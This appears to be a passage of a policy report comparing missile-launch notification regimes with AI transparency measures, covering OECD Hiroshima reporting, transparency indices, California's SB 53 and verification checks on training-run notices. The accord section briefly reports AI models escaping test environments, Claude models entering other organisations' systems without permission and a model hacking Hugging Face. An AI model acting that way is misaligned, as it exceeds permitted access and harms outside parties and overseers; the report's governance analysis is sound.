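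### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and publishing a report on each significant new release. It does not call for notice of training runs or disclosure of training compute.

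Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has collected reports on how companies apply the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original form, which had 39 questions on subjects from risk assessment to the labelling of AI-generated content. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may file a report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has endorsed the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot file.

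The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, file at least once every 12 months and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left nothing blank and that its links work. They do not check the substance of the answers, but they may remove an organisation from the list of participants if they learn that it filed false information or acted inconsistently with its report.

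The OECD publishes every report in full, a large improvement on the Hague Code's confidential declarations. But those declarations include a count of launches, while readers cannot tell from OpenAI's reports under the Hiroshima code how many large models it trained.

Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, and most did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. Some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations and referred readers to documents that the developers hosted on their own websites and could later change. The answers were vague partly because many questions only required a company to confirm that it had a certain policy.

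Writing the reports helped companies find gaps in their own policies and work out which staff were responsible for what. Officials who compile biological weapons returns have benefited in the same way.

### Who files and who does not

According to the OECD's public list, organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from 2025 filed again. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, have gone more than a year without a new report. Fourteen of the 16 that filed again did so late, having first filed in the spring of 2025 or earlier and returned in June 2026 or later. Some may have been waiting for a revised form that the OECD launched at the end of May, but the 12-month rule evidently did little to make organisations report on time.

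Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google filed in both years. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed.

At the launch of the revised form, the OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had filed a report, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. They have not broken the pledge yet, because it had no firm deadline and the OECD will include reports in its next analysis if they arrive by mid-January 2027. Another 15 organisations, including Anthropic, filed reports without being on the list of pledges.

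The membership gives considerable support to the prediction that those with the least to declare would join most readily. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 filers, which included a Korean preparatory school that filed again in 2026. The company that runs the Paris metro joined in 2026. TELUS Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm, marked several sections of its 2025 report as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Such members add to the total, as Andorra and Tuvalu do in the Hague Code.

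But several of the companies with the most to declare also joined at the start. The prediction fits how much a company discloses better than whether it joins. A frontier developer can file a Hiroshima report without revealing anything valuable to its rivals.

### What the 2026 revision changed

*Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) explains that several questions in the new form combine tick boxes with space for a description. The OECD also separated the questions for companies that build models from those for companies that only use them, and added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It hoped a simpler form would attract small firms.

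The boxes make the answers much easier to count than they were in the essays of 2025. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examined 31 reports and found that 26 of the organisations build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These figures show only what the organisations report about themselves.

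Filings rose by 40%, which fits the prediction that simple forms would bring in more filers, but the form may not be the main reason. Ten of the 19 organisations that filed for the first time in 2026 were French, and no French organisation had filed in 2025. The OECD launched the new form in Paris while France held the G7 presidency. Japan, which held the presidency when the G7 wrote the code, supplied nine of the first 24 reports. A host government could produce the same pattern with any form by urging its own companies to file.

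The other half of the prediction, that content would improve less than participation, is harder to judge. The reports have become easier to compare, an improvement that made Russo and Choi's article possible. But nobody seems to have tested whether the new answers are more precise or more accurate. The largest gain in numbers also came from organisations that do not train frontier models.

### Scores for promises and openness

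Researchers have tried to measure how well companies keep other voluntary promises. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments from the Biden White House, including safety testing and protecting their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on its public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%. Of the commitments the paper highlights, securing model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy, had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

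The study could count only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero here may still have protected its models. Companies have fair reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The scores measure whether an outsider could confirm that a company had kept its promises, which was not possible for about half of what the companies promised.

The broadest measure of openness is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria about how a company builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it. Two researchers scored each company on every criterion and agreed on 89% of the scores before discussing the rest. They then gave the companies a chance to correct the scores. The corrections raised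 the average score by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

| Year | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

The sharp fall in the averages in 2025 cannot show how much companies' openness declined, because the researchers had changed the test. They kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

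The participation rate is better evidence because it does not depend on the criteria. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

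Microsoft had the time and willingness to file a Hiroshima report that same spring, and Cohere filed one in 2026. Anthropic filed with the OECD in April 2025 but did not submit a report to the index, so the index's researchers compiled one from public documents. These companies completed a form that let them choose how much detail to give, but did not complete one whose answers would be publicly scored. Bogen and colleagues note that Hiroshima participants also resisted a proposal by University of Tokyo researchers to score their reports.

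### Disclosure of training compute

Public disclosure of training compute rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports a total score on compute criteria of 17% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Among the eight developers scored in both years, the rise was concentrated in two, which gained 86 percentage points each. None of the others moved by more than 14.

Wan and colleagues found that by 2025 only two of 13 companies, IBM and Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, disclosed the compute used for their final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 criteria about data, compute and other ingredients of a model, and Mistral met none. Nine of the 13 companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, but that information is easy to disclose and often already public.

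The changed criteria cannot explain every case. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but a year later it gave no figure for its new one. The earlier run was less than 1% of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law applies, so the figure was probably not a valuable secret. AI21 still had one of the three highest scores in the index, which suggests that even fairly open companies drop a disclosure when nobody requires it.

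The companies that disclosed most about compute were not the ones whose training runs a government would most want to know about. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, but it does not compete to train the largest models. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a public ranking can persuade a large developer to disclose about as much as its peers, but not more.

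### Safety policies after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies on severe risks from their models. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, assess its models against them, and stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below them. They also agreed to assess models before and during training "as appropriate".

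Twenty companies eventually signed, with a self-imposed deadline of February 2025 for publishing a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). They missed the deadline even though anyone could see that a policy was missing. So public visibility is not enough to ensure compliance when the penalty is small, as the earlier model of when to give notice would predict.

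It would be hard to show that any of the 12 companies that did publish had broken its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done it. The Hague Code's promise of "maximum possible restraint" is vague in the same way.

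Promises tied to a release are easier to check. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was significantly late with the safety documents for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers criticised Google because the model was already in use without those documents. They could not have complained about an overdue report on a model Google had never mentioned.

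### California's law and its imitators

California turned several of these voluntary practices into legal duties with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work into stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

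A large developer must publish a safety policy, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Misleading the public about catastrophic risk is an offence, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

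| | Hague Code declaration | Hiroshima report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Subscribing states | Eligible organisations that choose to | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| How often | Yearly | At least every 12 months | At each release; about every three months for internal use |
| Who can read it | Other subscribing states | Everyone | Everyone, except for the summaries on internal use |
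| Count of launches or training runs | Launches in the past year | None | None |
| Penalty for not filing | None | Removal from a list | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 applies to a company once it starts a large enough training run, but it does not require the company to tell anyone that the run has started. California would probably learn of the model from a summary on internal use or from the report at release. The summaries are the nearest thing in American law to notice of internal use, and they go to an office whose staff prepare for disasters. The public cannot learn from them which models a company is using in private.

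In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment a year after it passed. They describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The checking is the less developed part. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They treat basic questions, such as how detailed a safety policy must be, as unsettled. One of the paper's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers has joined OpenAI.

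California also cannot easily adjust the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that early drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final text, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. This process is more flexible than the Hague Code's consensus rule but less flexible than the European system.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, as Singer and colleagues note. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. These changes improve incident reporting and supervision, but neither requires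 developers to give notice before training.

### Proposals on internal use

Other proposals would require companies to disclose more about models they have not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists information that developers could disclose about the models their own staff use, including for AI research, as a basis for rules under the Californian, New York and European systems. It identifies two risks, that companies might treat the list as the most they need to do and that news of one company's progress in automating research could make others speed up. It describes the second risk as minimal because more transparency would help regulators oversee the companies. This argument is weak because overseeing one company does not stop a rival from reading its disclosure and speeding up. Confidential filing, as in California, would address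 the problem more directly.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that the plan would give the federal government a closer look at this work at a time when a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping its relations with developers. Such a requirement would fill a gap in California's SB 53, whose summaries cover the risks a company has assessed but not how much of its research AI systems already do.

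### What companies do when rivals hold back

The third prediction was that if a leading party gave no notice, others would stop giving it. Some companies' safety policies have allowed for something like this. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its policy of October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the danger. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

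Russia gave a similar reason for suspending its Hague Code notices in 2008. The companies' clauses are more careful, because they set conditions in advance and commit the companies to a public explanation. The clauses also concern safeguards, which are expensive and can delay a release. They are therefore evidence that frontier developers take rivals' conduct into account, but not that any developer would stop filing reports.

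However, companies seem to keep filing even when competitors do not. Meta and xAI stayed out of the Hiroshima scheme in 2025, yet Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google filed again in 2026. Amazon's lapse does not seem to have led any other company to leave. A Hiroshima report takes a large company some staff time and gives its competitors almost nothing, so the company has no strong reason to withdraw when they don't take part.

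Training compute is a harder test of the prediction, because rivals can use the figure. OpenAI stopped disclosing it with GPT-4 in 2023, and by 2025 no leading American developer in the index published it for its main model. This fits the prediction. But Google and Anthropic had their own commercial reasons for secrecy and may not have been copying OpenAI, and the compute scores in the index rose in the year after OpenAI stopped disclosing. The prediction should probably be limited to information whose disclosure hurts the developer. Under an AI code, a frontier developer might keep filing a general yearly statement whatever its rivals did, but stop sending training notices soon after it learned that its rivals were sending none.

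### Law and reputation

Companies do some reporting for the sake of their reputations. No law required the Hiroshima reports, and 12 companies published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. The OECD paper *The HAIP reporting framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers about their motives. The companies wrote for several audiences, and in addressing international bodies they mainly wanted to be visible in discussions of AI governance and to align with international norms.

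However, law was already influencing these voluntary reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, points out that companies in the first round emphasised European legislation as a guide to how they govern AI. A company that has prepared documents for the European Commission can reuse much of the work in a voluntary report, and one that expects regulation may publish a safety policy early to try to influence the rules. In both cases, law would have prompted a filing that looks voluntary.

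Comparisons between companies do not settle the matter. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both are large American developers, and SB 53 had been in force for about half a year, so whatever the law achieved, it left companies a lot of room to differ. Ranks are relative, though, so xAI could have fallen without its practices getting worse.

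A better test would follow the same companies from 2025 to 2027 and compare the disclosures SB 53 requires with those it does not. The law requires companies to publish a safety policy and a report when they release a model, but not the amount of training compute. Researchers scored the 2025 transparency index before the law took effect, so it could serve as the baseline if the relevant criteria stayed the same. If safety policies and release reports improved while compute remained undisclosed, the law would be the likely cause. If companies also disclosed more about compute, public pressure or a change in the market would be a better explanation.

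The evidence so far suggests only that concern for reputation has led many large developers to publish something every year or so, but has not led the leading ones to publish the size of their training runs. There is less evidence about the effect of law. The European rule on training compute requires companies to notify the Commission privately, so the public cannot tell whether they obey it, and California does not require companies to disclose training compute.

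## Checks that a voluntary code for AI could add

Outsiders cannot tell how large a training run is by watching the building, and the leading developers do not publish the figure. To check whether a training notice is true, a government therefore needs help from the developer, its suppliers or its staff. Around 2000, governments planned similar co-operation on missile launches, but little of it went ahead.

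### The missile centres that never opened

In 1999, Russia proposed an international launch-monitoring centre. Alberque and colleagues see the proposal as part of a broader Russian effort to reduce American enthusiasm for missile defence by offering more openness about missiles. The United States had little reason to accept that bargain, and the centre would have needed American satellite data to work well. The negotiators of the Hague Code left the centre out.

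In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share missile warning data around the clock. The data would eventually cover ballistic missiles with ranges as short as 500 kilometres. The officers' reports would give the time and place of impact, which a notice under the Code leaves out. An officer could have compared a government's announcement with data from both countries' sensors.

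In December 2000 the two countries also agreed to give notice before and after launches. The sender would have had to confirm each launch within 48 hours, so the recipient could have told whether a test had gone ahead or been postponed.

Both plans stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush became president and gave missile defence priority. Alberque and colleagues add that Russia refused to start the notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. In April 2008, Bush told Vladimir Putin he worried that a test launch could cause a misunderstanding and lead to nuclear war, but nothing seems to have come of the conversation. Talks resumed under Barack Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

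The main obstacles were the two countries' argument over missile defence, to which they had tied the plans, and questions about money and liability for a shared building that would not arise with a simple notice. Technology was less of an obstacle, since both countries had warning systems and had settled how many support staff the centre would need.

Governments did accept visits, which were easier to arrange and revealed less than the other checks. The Code encourages states to consider inviting foreign observers to their launch sites, and lets the host decide how much they see. Norway did so in 2004, Japan in 2005 and France, at its site in French Guiana, in 2011 and 2022. Diplomats also visited a Japanese spaceport in 2026. The hosts needed no new agreement or permanent staff. However, five visits in 22 years are very few for an agreement with well over a hundred members, and a visitor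 to a launch site cannot verify how many launches took place there the year before.

### Six checks on a training notice

Suppose a developer tells its government that it will start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in March. The government may want to know whether the run took place, whether it used the stated amount of compute and whether the developer has started any other large runs without notice. The last is the hardest to check, because the records of the announced run can't show whether there were others.

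| Check | What it could confirm | Access it needs | Ready now? | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Dates and compute of announced runs, and whether records leave room for others | Computing records, budgets and staff | Partly; auditors have no agreed standard to apply | High, unless the auditor reports only conclusions |
| Reports by cloud and chip suppliers | How many chips a developer had, where and when | Sales and billing records | Mostly, for rented chips | Low to moderate |
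| Records kept by hardware | Whether chips worked on an undeclared run | Secure chips and samples of their records | No | Moderate, and higher if inspectors repeat part of the training |
| Notice after a run | Nothing alone, but it gives other checks a final figure to test | None | Yes | Low if compute is given as a range |
| Visit to a data centre | That the site exists and roughly what equipment it holds | Escorted entry | Yes | Moderate |
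| Protected reporting by staff | That an unannounced run took place | A safe channel and a waiver of confidentiality | Nearly; companies could change their contracts | Low until somebody reports |

An auditor could check for large undeclared training runs without seeing the model, because a data centre's scheduling software records which chips worked on each job and for how long. The chips in the earlier example each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A developer with 200,000 of these chips has about 440 million chip-hours in a quarter. If the auditor can account for 95% of them, the remaining 22 million are enough for only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the auditor could rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that quarter.

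The conclusion depends on the auditor having a complete list of the developer's chips and trustworthy job records. A developer could leave a rented site off the list or label a training job as customer service. It would also usually choose and pay the auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

Rival developers would have the necessary expertise and a stronger motive to find faults. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those tests could have exposed dangerous behaviour in a model already on sale, but they would not have uncovered a secret training run. A developer would also be very reluctant to show its training schedule to its closest competitor.

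Suppliers can provide the list of chips that an auditor needs. A cloud company records how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. It also controls the building's electricity meters, so it could look for the regular power pattern that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later.

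Supplier reports are less useful when a developer owns its data centres. Google also designs its own AI chips, so an outsider would have to ask the companies that manufacture them. When a developer rents, its supplier may also be a competitor, as Amazon and SpaceXAI are to Anthropic. Such a supplier already knows how much computing power its customer has, so the developer would lose less secrecy if the supplier also reported the figure confidentially to a government.

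Records generated by the chips would be harder to falsify than a company's spreadsheets. Missile control has a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow gave each other the measurements that their test missiles broadcast in flight, such as speed and acceleration. Alberque and colleagues write that the treaty ruled out encrypting these signals, with a few exceptions. The two rivals shared data directly from their weapons for 15 years, from when the treaty took effect in December 1994 until the provisions lapsed in December 2009, though they did so under a binding treaty with inspections.

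In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's parameters, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The developer would keep records of the training, and an inspector could repeat a small part of the training to see whether it produced the same fingerprint.

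The inspector would not have to examine every chip. At Colossus 2, a month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP might occupy 4.5% of the chips. If the inspector read that month's records from 65 chips picked at random, the chance of including at least one from the run would be

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁶⁵ ≈ 0.95

A small sample could therefore reveal a run that satellites would miss. But the system would have to work on chips that the developer physically controls and might tamper with, and nobody appears to have used such a system at a frontier data centre. The inspector would also need the developer's data and code to repeat part of the training, but could do this on the developer's machines.

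A notice after each run is much simpler. Within a month of finishing, the developer would report the actual dates and the range of compute it used, or say that it had cancelled the run. This would deal with the delays that could make training notices useless. The European Union already requires developers to document the compute used to train general-purpose models, so many would already have the figure. A developer could still hide a run by leaving it out of both notices, but one that used ten times the compute it announced would have to admit it or put a false figure in writing.

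Visits to data centres would share some of the weaknesses of visits to launch sites. A visitor could confirm that a supplier had delivered roughly the reported amount of equipment, but could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at the racks. Visits would be more useful if the host let visitors install a power meter or choose at short notice which building to enter.

Staff are the most likely source of information about a training run that appears in no records outsiders can obtain. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before one of those models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the newspaper, the company ignored the concerns.

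California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but an unannounced training run might not count as such a risk. Companies that joined a code could promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against anyone who reported an unannounced run to whoever receives the notices. They would also have to tell staff which runs they had announced, so that staff could tell when one was missing.

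### How the checks change the decision

In the earlier model, giving notice is at least as good for a developer as secrecy once the chance of detection, p, reaches v/(v + L), where v is the value of secrecy and L is the loss from discovery. Auditors, supplier reports, hardware records and staff channels mainly raise p, and visits raise it slightly. Notices after a run mainly raise L, because a developer caught giving a false figure cannot claim that it forgot to file a form. Publishing an auditor's findings or adding a legal penalty would also raise L.

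Suppose keeping a training run secret is worth twice the loss from having it revealed, and there is a 10% chance each month that somebody reveals a six-month run. The effects below are invented, and in the model each check detects runs independently of the others.

| Change | Chance of detection | Chance needed for notice to pay | Does notice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 0.47 | 0.67 | No |
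| Protection for staff doubles the monthly chance to 20% | 0.74 | 0.67 | Yes |
| An auditor has a 50% chance of finding the run | 0.73 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Notices after runs double the loss | 0.47 | 0.50 | No |
| An auditor and notices after runs | 0.73 | 0.50 | Yes |

If secrecy is instead worth ten times the original loss, the required chance of detection starts at 0.91. Staff protection, an auditor and later notices would then be enough only if all three were used. Together, they would bring the chance of detection to 0.87 and the required chance to 0.83.

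A late audit deters less than the table suggests, because a developer keeps the benefit of a secret run even if an auditor finds it a year later.

### The White House accord

Six companies accepted the principle of outside auditors on 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

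- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that they help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the teams' and auditors' reports and oversees repairs.

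The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

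The companies went from signing to setting dates in about nine weeks, while the Hague Code took three years to negotiate. Congress was unlikely to move faster. Duball reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which they can revise without new legislation. They also left open the possibility that governments might later turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the self-regulation framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

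The main argument against it is that a company faces no set penalty for breaking its promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is close to what diplomats mean when they call the Hague Code politically binding. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Reputation and existing law still put some pressure on companies. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and shareholders might sue a listed company that made false statements about its audits. But a lawsuit over a hacking incident does not penalize a company for failing to report a training run.

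The timetable also has a large gap, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive the auditor's findings long after releasing the model. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to help decide what to assess. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and a critical finding that stays there will do little to raise L.

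The accord is also weak as a check on training notices because none of its four layers involves telling the government that a run has begun. An auditor may learn about a run while examining how the company monitors its models, but has no notice to compare with the records. The companies could change this with little extra effort by asking their auditors to confirm each quarter whether they had announced every run above an agreed compute threshold. The accord would also not provide a full set of supplier records, because Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud suppliers, did not sign.

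By January, outsiders should be able to test the accord by asking all six companies who their auditors are and what those auditors may examine. If several refuse to answer, the promise of independent checking will be worth much less. Even if all six name their auditors, that will show only that they have hired someone, so the first completed audit will be more informative.

### Whether checks would drive developers away

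One objection to all these checks is that the most important developers would stay out, and the missile record gives it some support. The Code's drafters got 93 states to adopt it partly by leaving out verification, but China still found its transparency measures too demanding. The joint centre in Moscow never opened. Talks on checks for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets.

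The incentive model explains the problem. A developer that stays out of a code faces none of its checks and breaks no promise by keeping quiet. Suppose that membership brings benefits worth m, that the checks cost k in money and staff time, and that there is a chance q that a rival learns the contents of a notice. A developer that intends to give honest notice should join when

m ≥ qv + k

Every check raises k, and a careless auditor also raises q. If secrecy is worth 10, raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the expected loss from leaks, from 0.5 to 1. A code could therefore deter its members from cheating but leave them without a good reason to stay.

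But the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its 193 members are considerably more than the Hague Code has. Its negotiators allowed companies to protect sensitive equipment and information during inspections, which kept q down. They also gave governments a reason to join by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The negotiations took more than a decade, and members accepted the inspections as part of a ban on weapons that most of them did not want. Even so, the treaty is good evidence that checks need not keep participants away if there is a penalty for staying out.

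Governments could also make staying out of an AI code less attractive. They buy AI services, help companies defend their networks and decide who receives some kinds of sensitive information. If they favoured developers that accepted an audit, m would rise without a new law on training. But a developer might then come to see the code as voluntary in name only and lobby against it.

Notices after runs and protection for staff would be sensible first checks, because they put little burden on an honest developer. Auditors could follow once they had a common standard and strict rules on confidentiality. Hardware records should wait until somebody has shown that they work. However, the missile record is a reason to make at least one check mandatory, since states that could choose whether to invite observers rarely did.

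The checks should also be in a separate agreement from the notices, as New START's inspections were separate from the 1988 agreement on launch notices. If an AI company had a dispute with its auditor, or a government objected to a visit, the parties could suspend the check and keep giving notice.
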